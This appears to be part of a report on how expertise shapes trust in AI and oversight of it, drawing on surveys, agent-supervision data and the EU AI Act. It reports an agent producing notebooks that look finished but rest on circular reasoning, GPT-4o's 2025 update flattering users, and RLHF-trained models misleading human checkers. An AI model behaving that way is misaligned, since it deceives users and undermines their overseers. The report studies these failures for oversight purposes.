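Differences among the experts are a further sign that knowledge of AI isn't the whole explanation. Among male experts, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Only 36% of female experts did, which is closer to the general public's 17% than to the men's figure. The women are unlikely to know that much less about AI, though they may work in different parts of the field. Experts also differed by workplace, with 60% of those at universities having little or no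 confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business.

Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, also shows that AI experts are more optimistic than the public about AI's effect on medicine, education and jobs. Rossi (2026) points out in *When experts and the public see AI differently* that this comparison uses Pew's 2024 data, which is now two years old. The chapter therefore does not independently confirm Pew's findings.

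The Index also includes forecasts of how many US adults will use AI for companionship every day between 2027 and 2040. Experts expected more people to do so than the public did, and considered a wider range of outcomes. But those forecasts don't measure who was more worried, because one person may see an AI companion as a comfort and another as a threat to human relationships. In Pew's survey, 57% of the public and 37% of the experts were very worried that AI would reduce connection between people.

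### Does using AI make people less worried?

In Britain, people who use LLMs regularly trust them more and worry about them less. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. People who used an LLM at least weekly had 3.3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting information from one at least somewhat, depending on the topic, compared with everyone else. They also had about a third of the odds of being worried about the risks. Given that 70% of the whole sample were worried, that works out at very roughly 63% of regular users and 83% of the others.

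Using AI may reassure people, but those who expect it to be harmful are also less likely to use it. Even if using AI does reassure people, it may not make them better informed. A person who asks a chatbot about her health every week and misses most of its errors will think that most of its answers are good. In the same survey, 67% of respondents trusted LLMs at least somewhat on health and 69% on legal matters, where errors can be hard for lay people to recognise.

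Having a university degree had no significant effect on people's worry or on their overall attitude to LLMs. This result does not show whether domain expertise matters, because Enock and Margetts did not record people's fields of study or occupations.

The sample also overrepresented AI users. Enock and Margetts recruited respondents through Prolific, a website whose members take part in online studies, and 93% of them had used an LLM. A 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC put the UK figure at 58%. The comparison between regular users and others may still hold, but overall trust was probably higher in the sample than in the UK as a whole.

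Enthusiasm and worry often go together. In the UK survey, 77% were enthusiastic about the benefits of LLMs and 70% were worried about the risks, so at least 47% were both. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, based on interviews with Claude users in December 2025, also describes people who felt both hope and alarm. An Israeli lawyer used AI to save time reviewing contracts, but feared he was losing the ability to read them himself. His fear depends on the AI being good at the job, because otherwise he would still have to read the contracts.

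### Which other fears depend on how capable people think AI is?

Pew's results give little reason to think that a high opinion of AI removes the fear of false information. Experts rated AI more highly than the public did on many tasks, and 61% of experts who had used a chatbot found it extremely or very helpful, compared with 33% of users among the public. Yet similar shares of both groups were very worried about inaccurate information. The question was about the danger to people in general, so an expert could be confident of catching errors herself and still worry about everyone else. A patient could likewise trust her own chatbot and assume that other people are more easily fooled.

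Experts and the public were equally likely to worry about bias, at 55% of each group. Similar shares, 57% of experts and 55% of the public, wanted more say over how AI is used in their lives. Any difference in how capable the two groups think AI is has not produced a large gap on either question.

Fear of losing control of AI is harder to study. In theory, it should depend partly on how capable people think AI is, because a system that can't act effectively on its own is unlikely to escape human control. But it also requires believing that AI might act against human wishes, and a person who thinks AI is highly capable may still expect it to do as it is told.

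Americans seem to worry more about what people will do with AI than about AI acting on its own. In November and December 2025, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 US adults, including people who don't use AI, through the polling company YouGov. *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese news report on the survey, says respondents could mark which of 20 possible harms worried them. Job loss came first, at 64%, followed by dependence on AI for thinking, at 56%, and misinformation, at 52%. Respondents marked crime, surveillance and terrorism much more often than AI acting on its own.

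We can't tell from that ranking whether people dismiss loss of control because they think AI is weak, since AI would also have to be capable to do much damage in a criminal's hands. Wiblin, summarising an interview with Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, lists uncontrollable AI among the fears behind Americans' growing concern. Some people with this fear may be thinking of a machine that disobeys its makers, and others of a technology that spreads whether they want it or not. In Pew's 2024 survey, 59% of adults said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives.

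Public concern has not simply followed improvements in the technology either. About four in ten US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 2022, according to McClain and colleagues. The share rose to about half in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, and was still about half in August 2024, although AI models had improved a good deal in between. The rise in 2023 could be due to what people saw ChatGPT do or to what they heard about it.

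### What about domain expertise?

None of these surveys measured how well people knew the subjects they had seen AI work on. Pew and Anthropic compared the public with people who work in AI, but the two groups also differ in their interests and in how much AI they see. Enock and Margetts measured education and self-rated digital skills. So it remains untested whether a doctor who catches a chatbot's mistakes becomes more worried about AI medical advice, or less worried about superhuman AI, than a patient who misses them.

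Experiments could directly test whether people's beliefs about AI capability affect their fears. In Morabito and colleagues' study, telling people that a model was stronger than it really was raised their opinion of its intelligence. With one more question, about job losses or loss of control, the researchers could have learned whether it also changed people's fears.

A person's occupation is, for now, the nearest substitute for domain expertise. Anthropic used Claude to classify whether survey respondents thought AI threatened their jobs. Respondents in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI mentioned this worry three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* reports that in the YouGov survey, fear of job losses rose with education. That may be because more educated people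 more often do office work that LLMs can do.

These workers may know better than outsiders what AI can do in their field, but they also have more to lose from it, and the data don't show how much each factor shapes their views. Anthropic also found that people early in their careers were much more likely to be worried. They may be too easily impressed by AI, since they usually have less domain expertise than their senior colleagues. But a junior programmer could be a poor judge of AI's code and still be right to worry, because junior positions made up a shrinking share of Anthropic's technical hiring, according to Wilmers and colleagues.

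## How do these differences affect deployment decisions and everyday checking of AI?

The person who approves an AI system for an organisation often knows less about the work than the people who will use the system. A hospital's finance director may approve a system for drafting discharge letters after seeing a demonstration, but a doctor has to notice when a letter gives the wrong dose. The director hears only about errors that somebody noticed and reported.

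### Do executives and workers agree on what AI is worth?

Executives tend to expect more from AI than workers do. The best evidence comes from surveys described in *CEOs are mandating that employees use AI. They're hardly using it themselves* (Zillman, 2026). The economist Nicholas Bloom and 12 other scholars asked more than 6,000 senior executives in four countries and 3,000 US employees what AI would do over the next three years. Executives expected it to raise US productivity by 2.3% and cut employment in US firms by 1.2%. Employees expected increases of 0.9% in productivity and about 0.5% in employment.

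Nearly 70% of the executives used AI at work for less than an hour a week, including 28% who never used it. But US employees averaged 1.8 hours a week and US executives 1.7, so the amount of use can't explain the gap.

Bloom suspects the executives are closer to the truth because employees don't see the full picture. He described an executive who listened to employees discuss how AI might make their work more efficient, while the executive was wondering whether to cut a job or reshape the whole division. An employee may be right that AI saves her half an hour a day without knowing what her employer could do by reorganising her department. But the executive may not know which parts of the employee's job AI would do badly. It is too early to check the forecasts, and the two groups may not have worked for the same firms.

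Companies with a commercial interest in AI have found larger gaps. In a 2026 survey of 5,000 office workers by the AI consulting firm Section, reported by SmarterX, 40% of non-managers said AI saved them no time, while 40% of executives said it saved them more than eight hours a week. The executives' figure is hard to reconcile with Bloom's survey, in which only 7% of executives used AI for more than five hours a week. If the two samples were alike, about a third of executives would be saving more than eight hours a week by using AI for five hours or less. That is possible, but it seems more likely that some overestimated the savings.

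Kelly Services, a staffing firm, reports that 70% of executives think AI should free up time for activities such as mentoring, and that 47% of workers say they are getting that time. The executives were saying what they hope for and the workers what they have experienced, so the gap doesn't show that the two groups disagree about how well AI works.

These surveys can't show that workers' knowledge of their jobs makes them better judges of AI than their bosses. None of the surveys measured the time AI saved, and workers may misjudge it too, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did. INFORMS's *The AI Divide at Work* (2026), an overview of several surveys, also attributes much of the difference between employers' and employees' views of AI to employees' worries about privacy, job security and whether their employers are preparing them for change.

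### Work that only looks finished

Executives may also overestimate AI's value because some of the work it produces is poor in ways that are hard for them to see. Researchers at Stanford and BetterUp, a coaching company, coined the word "workslop" for AI-generated content that "appears polished but lacks real substance" (quoted in Axios, *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*, 2025).

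404 Media's *AI 'Workslop' Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable* describes a survey of 1,150 workers. Particle.news' *Survey Quantifies AI 'Workslop' Draining Productivity and Trust* reports that 40% had received workslop in the previous month and said they spent an average of 1 hour 56 minutes dealing with each instance. The researchers estimated the cost at $186 per worker per month, or about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. These two figures agree only if the monthly cost applies just to the 40% who receive workslop (4,000 × $186 × 12 ≈ $8.9 million).

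Workslop can make AI look useful to the sender. Suppose an analyst saves an hour by having a chatbot write a report, and her colleague then spends 1 hour 56 minutes repairing it. The company has lost 56 minutes, but the analyst will truthfully say that AI saved her an hour, and an executive who adds up such answers will count that hour as a gain.

The survey depends on recipients' ability to recognise workslop. A recipient who doesn't know the subject may think a hollow report is fine and pass it on, and one who dislikes AI may blame it for a colleague's own bad writing. The 40% figure could be too low or too high. BetterUp also sells services to employers with such problems, although the involvement of Stanford researchers makes the survey somewhat more credible than a purely commercial one.

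Other figures on the subject come from companies alone:

| Company and its business | Finding |
|---|---|
| Zety, advice on writing CVs | More than half of 1,000 US workers had received workslop from a manager |
| Workday, workplace software | Regular AI users lose almost 40% of their productivity gains to fixing its mistakes |
| Zapier, automation software | AI users spend about 4.5 hours a week revising its output, but 1% say it makes them less productive |

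Zety published its own figure, HR Dive reports Workday's, and Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* reports Zapier's. Zapier's two results are compatible if AI saves most people more than 4.5 hours a week. The results could also arise because people notice the quick first draft more than the slow repairs. The survey data can't distinguish between these explanations.

*AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. The figure doesn't show how often they did so or whether the output was wrong. Skipping the check is reasonable when little is at stake, but it wasn't for Deloitte Australia, which had to apologise for AI-generated errors in a A$440,000 report for the Australian federal government.

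### Twenty professionals and one flawed model

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, published in October 2026, shows how an AI agent can produce work that its user doesn't understand. Ma, Iqbal and colleagues recruited 20 professionals at a large technology company, five each from data science, design, product management and software engineering. All used the same agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6, for the same data-science task. They had 30 minutes to do the task, which the company had used to test job applicants, giving them several days but no AI.

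Participants had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, and submit it in a notebook, a document that combines code, results and commentary. The data did not record who had left, as the instructions stated, so they had to construct a substitute for that information and consider what their results could prove.

Left to itself, the agent made the basic mistake of using some of the data both to decide which employees counted as leavers and to predict who the leavers were. If it labels everyone who works more than ten hours of overtime a week as a leaver, for example, a model given the overtime data will "predict" these people almost perfectly, but only by reproducing the ten-hour rule, which shows nothing about who actually leaves. Such models scored above 90% for accuracy in the researchers' tests, which made a worthless result look excellent.

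Ma, Iqbal and colleagues classed eight participants as experts and twelve as novices, based on their own ratings of their data-science skills and experience. After the task, the researchers asked participants about their models, including how each model identified leavers, what data it used to predict them, and whether its reasoning was circular.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Average understanding score | 51% | 22% |
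| Ran all the code and produced example results | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average score for the validity of the notebook | 59% | 50% |
| Models with circular reasoning | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

Experts understood their work better than novices but completed less of it. Two designers completed the whole task but scored zero on understanding. Across both groups, the notebooks of people who understood their work well were on average 30% complete, compared with 76% for the rest. A manager who saw only the notebooks would probably have preferred the work of people who couldn't explain it.

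Two experts, both data scientists, noticed or deliberately avoided circular reasoning, while no novice noticed it. But none of the 11 people whose models contained the flaw, including four experts, realised it was there. Expertise seems to have helped a few people avoid the mistake, but not find it once the agent had made it.

Three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding. One of them, a senior data scientist, handed the work to several agents, did not look at their intermediate steps, and ran out of time to review the result. He told the researchers he usually worked this way.

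Although experts are better able to see the agent's faults, they also tended to trust it more (a correlation of 0.51). Part of that correlation may come from AI experience rather than domain expertise, because the measure of expertise included how often participants used AI for data science. Participants who trusted the agent more were much more confident in what they submitted (a correlation of 0.68), but their notebooks were no more complete or valid.

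Some participants asked the agent to check its own work. One had agents criticise one another, and another asked whether the notebook met all the requirements. Both notebooks were complete, but their circular reasoning went unnoticed. Asking about the requirements was unlikely to reveal it, since a notebook can contain everything required and still be wrong.

The study is too small to show how large any of these differences are. The 29-point gap in understanding has a standard error of about 17 points, calculated from the published averages and spreads, so it could be due to chance. All the participants worked for one company, rated their own expertise, and had far less time than the task was meant to take. With a day instead of half an hour, the experts might have finished and the novices might have learned more.

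### Which parts of an agent's work do people check?

Anthropic's records of its coding agent, Claude Code, show how a much larger number of people supervise an agent in their ordinary work. jc-aiwiki summarises a study from February 2026, when the agent by default asked permission for each action. New users switched to approving everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn is the work the agent does after one message from the user.)

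These trends make sense together if people stop approving every step as they gain experience and watch for signs of trouble instead. But The Decoder stresses that interruptions rose only slightly, from one turn in 20 to about one in 11. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, notes that some people may just have changed a default setting to suit themselves. The records don't show whether the interruptions came at the right moments.

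By August, users were approving 97% of the agent's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate is not necessarily careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 1 in 100 were dangerous. But in a test, 1,053 paid testers stopped only about one in seven clearly dangerous actions, and fewer as a session went on. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also published the results in support of an automated check that replaces most of these requests.

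Users were much more critical of the agent's plans, rejecting 39% of them. Plans are written in ordinary language, so a user who knows what she wants can judge them without understanding each command. She also sees far fewer plans than permission requests, so she may still be paying attention when she reads them.

Knowledge of the task seems to matter more here than knowledge of programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions, in which Claude estimated each user's expertise from the transcript. Under the paper's definition, for example, an accountant who has never used Python is an expert at the task if she tells the agent exactly which accounting rules a program must enforce and catches a case it gets wrong.

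| Sessions rated by Claude | Novice | More expert |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded, with firm evidence such as passing tests | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Agent's output per message from the user | about 600 words | about 3,200 words (expert) |
| Abandoned, among sessions that ran into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Some of the link between expertise and success may come from how expertise was measured. Claude judged expertise partly by what users asked it to verify and whether they corrected it, and users who ask for checks and make corrections may also leave more evidence of success in the transcript. Experts also receive about five times as much text per message as novices do, so they have more to check, even if they are better at checking it.

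Outside programming, people differ greatly in whether they check AI answers at all. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six factual questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Participants could consult any other source. Some always did and others never did, and the choice depended mostly on attitudes such as their existing trust in chatbots, rather than on each answer. Neither habit directs attention to the answers that need checking, so people either waste effort or miss errors.

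Participants who consulted another AI system tended to do better, but those who used ordinary web search did not. Magnus's doubts about asking a second chatbot may still hold in everyday use, because the researchers chose the study's wrong answers themselves, so another system was not especially likely to repeat them.

### How do users' ratings affect later models?

Users' judgements can also shape the AI models that everyone uses later. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a company trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. People can't rate every answer, so the company usually trains a second model to predict their ratings and uses those predictions as the reward.

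The formula for perceived error shows why it matters who does the rating. Someone who approves every answer she doesn't object to will approve a share 1 − f of correct answers and 1 − h of wrong ones, where h is her detection rate and f her false alarm rate. By correcting a wrong answer, the model therefore raises its chance of approval by

(1 − f) − (1 − h) = h − f

The imaginary expert catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers, so a correct answer is 70 percentage points more likely to be approved than a wrong one. For the novice, who catches 15% of errors and wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers, the difference is only 13 points. If the model adopted a manner so reassuring that the novice approved everything, her approval of wrong answers would rise from 85% to 100%. That 15-point gain is slightly larger than the 13 points the model gains by being right.

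Something like this happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks probably contributed to the problem. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it liked it. It began to withdraw the update three days later.

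In this case, a company trained a model partly on ordinary users' approval, then let that approval outweigh the doubts of people who knew more about how the model should behave. The users' ratings were only one of several possible causes of the model's flattery, and flattery is a different fault from factual error.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether such training makes errors harder to find in an earlier experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, with rewards based on substitutes for human judgement. For one version of the story task, the reward came from a model trained on people's preferences between chatbot answers. For programs, it depended on passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had tended to check programs with a few simple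 tests.

People then had three minutes to decide whether an answer about a story was right and ten minutes for a program. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made people accept more of the models' mistakes. In that version of the story task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 47% to 70%. For programs, it rose by 18 percentage points.

The experiment had serious faults, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* Their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, explains that the training cut each story to its first 482 tokens (a few hundred words), although the stories averaged about 5,000, so in most cases the model could not have worked out the right answer. The model that supplied the reward never saw the story, so it could only reward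 answers that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues corrected these faults in one version of the experiment, accuracy rose along with the reward, but they did not repeat the part with human judges.

Wen and colleagues replied that shortening texts is common in training, and that they withheld the story on purpose because busy people can't check long documents. Their experiment is reasonable evidence of what can happen when whoever gives the reward can't check the answer, as novices often can't, but poor evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect. The models are also very old, and companies increasingly train on tasks where a computer can check the result.

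### Would expert review help?

Users catch few of an AI's errors, so an organisation can have experts review a random sample of the AI's output. The sample has to be random rather than drawn from complaints, because users complain only about the errors they notice. The errors that experts report also need checking, because mistaken reports can make a good system seem much worse than it is.

Sampling works much less well for rare, dangerous errors. If 1 answer in 1,000 is dangerous, an expert who reviews 100 answers and catches 80% of errors has a 92% chance of finding no dangerous answers. An organisation that worries about such errors would have to check every answer of the riskiest kind, such as those that recommend a dose.

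OpenAI's experience supports giving expert reviewers more influence, and the company said it would. But its testers were experts in how models behave, not in medicine or law. Experts should not replace users altogether, because lay people and experts want different things from an answer. A dietitian, for example, may not notice that her patients can't follow the answer.

### Does it help to form a view first?

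Another remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is one of several "cognitive forcing" methods, which make people think before they accept advice. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* and note that such methods can reduce over-reliance, but the effect varies between tasks and users. In a skin-diagnosis experiment, Xu and colleagues found that physicians benefited somewhat when an LLM explained its advice.

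The method is hardest for people who know little about the subject, since a patient with no idea what her symptoms mean has no view to commit to. She could still list all her symptoms and medicines before asking, which might prevent some of the omissions that spoiled the conversations in Bean and colleagues' study.

Users of an agent could decide in advance what a valid result needs. In the study by Ma, Iqbal and colleagues, that would have meant choosing how to identify leavers before the agent did. Five participants began by exploring the data and breaking the task into parts. Their notebooks scored 65% for validity and were 18% complete, compared with 51% and 82% for those who pasted the instructions into the agent. Four of the five were experts, so their expertise may explain some of the difference in validity. Their approach more clearly takes longer, and an employer who rewards finished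 work will discourage it.

### Do warnings help?

Chatbots commonly show a warning such as "AI can make mistakes". In an experiment published in November 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested whether fuller warnings work better. They randomly assigned 500 US adults to see either the standard warning or one of four sets of cards about the risks of LLMs. The cards described risks in general or in health specifically, and some also explained why those risks arise. All participants then read the same five health conversations between a user and ChatGPT.

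| Average rating (1 to 5) | Standard line | Fuller warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use an LLM | 3.97 | 3.85 |

The fuller warnings lowered trust, and health-specific ones lowered it further. People were slightly less confident about when to rely on an LLM with the fuller warnings than with the standard warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, people who knew more about AI were more confident with the fuller warnings, while those who enjoyed analytical thinking less were less confident.

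A person who learns that she can't tell good medical advice from bad should perhaps become less confident, and she would then be better calibrated. But lower confidence would not by itself make her better at judging the advice. The experiment did not test whether people accepted more right answers or rejected more wrong ones. If a warning only makes people more suspicious of everything, they will reject some good advice along with the bad.

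The warnings did reduce people's preference for LLMs over ordinary search for medical questions and for help living with a condition, but had no clear effect on their preference for LLMs as company when lonely. Advice about which tasks to bring to a chatbot may help novices more than advice to check its answers, because they can follow it without medical knowledge.

### What does EU law ask of human overseers?

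The EU's AI Act requires oversight of high-risk systems, such as some that employers use to choose between job applicants. Under Article 14, companies must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system safely. For some systems that identify people from their bodies or faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

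Awareness of automation bias, which Article 14 also covers, is probably the weakest of these protections. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, AI training did not stop flawed advice from lowering physicians' scores. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a hospital that gives a radiologist 30 seconds per scan could undo the software maker's efforts to keep her alert.

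Another part of the Act requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains. The experiments on wrong AI advice suggest that competence should mean skill at the specific task. Overseers also need authority because noticing an error is of little use if they can't overrule the system.

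These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the sections of the Act that contain both duties. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products. Even then, the rules will not cover most informal oversight, such as a patient deciding whether to believe a general chatbot's answer about a rash.
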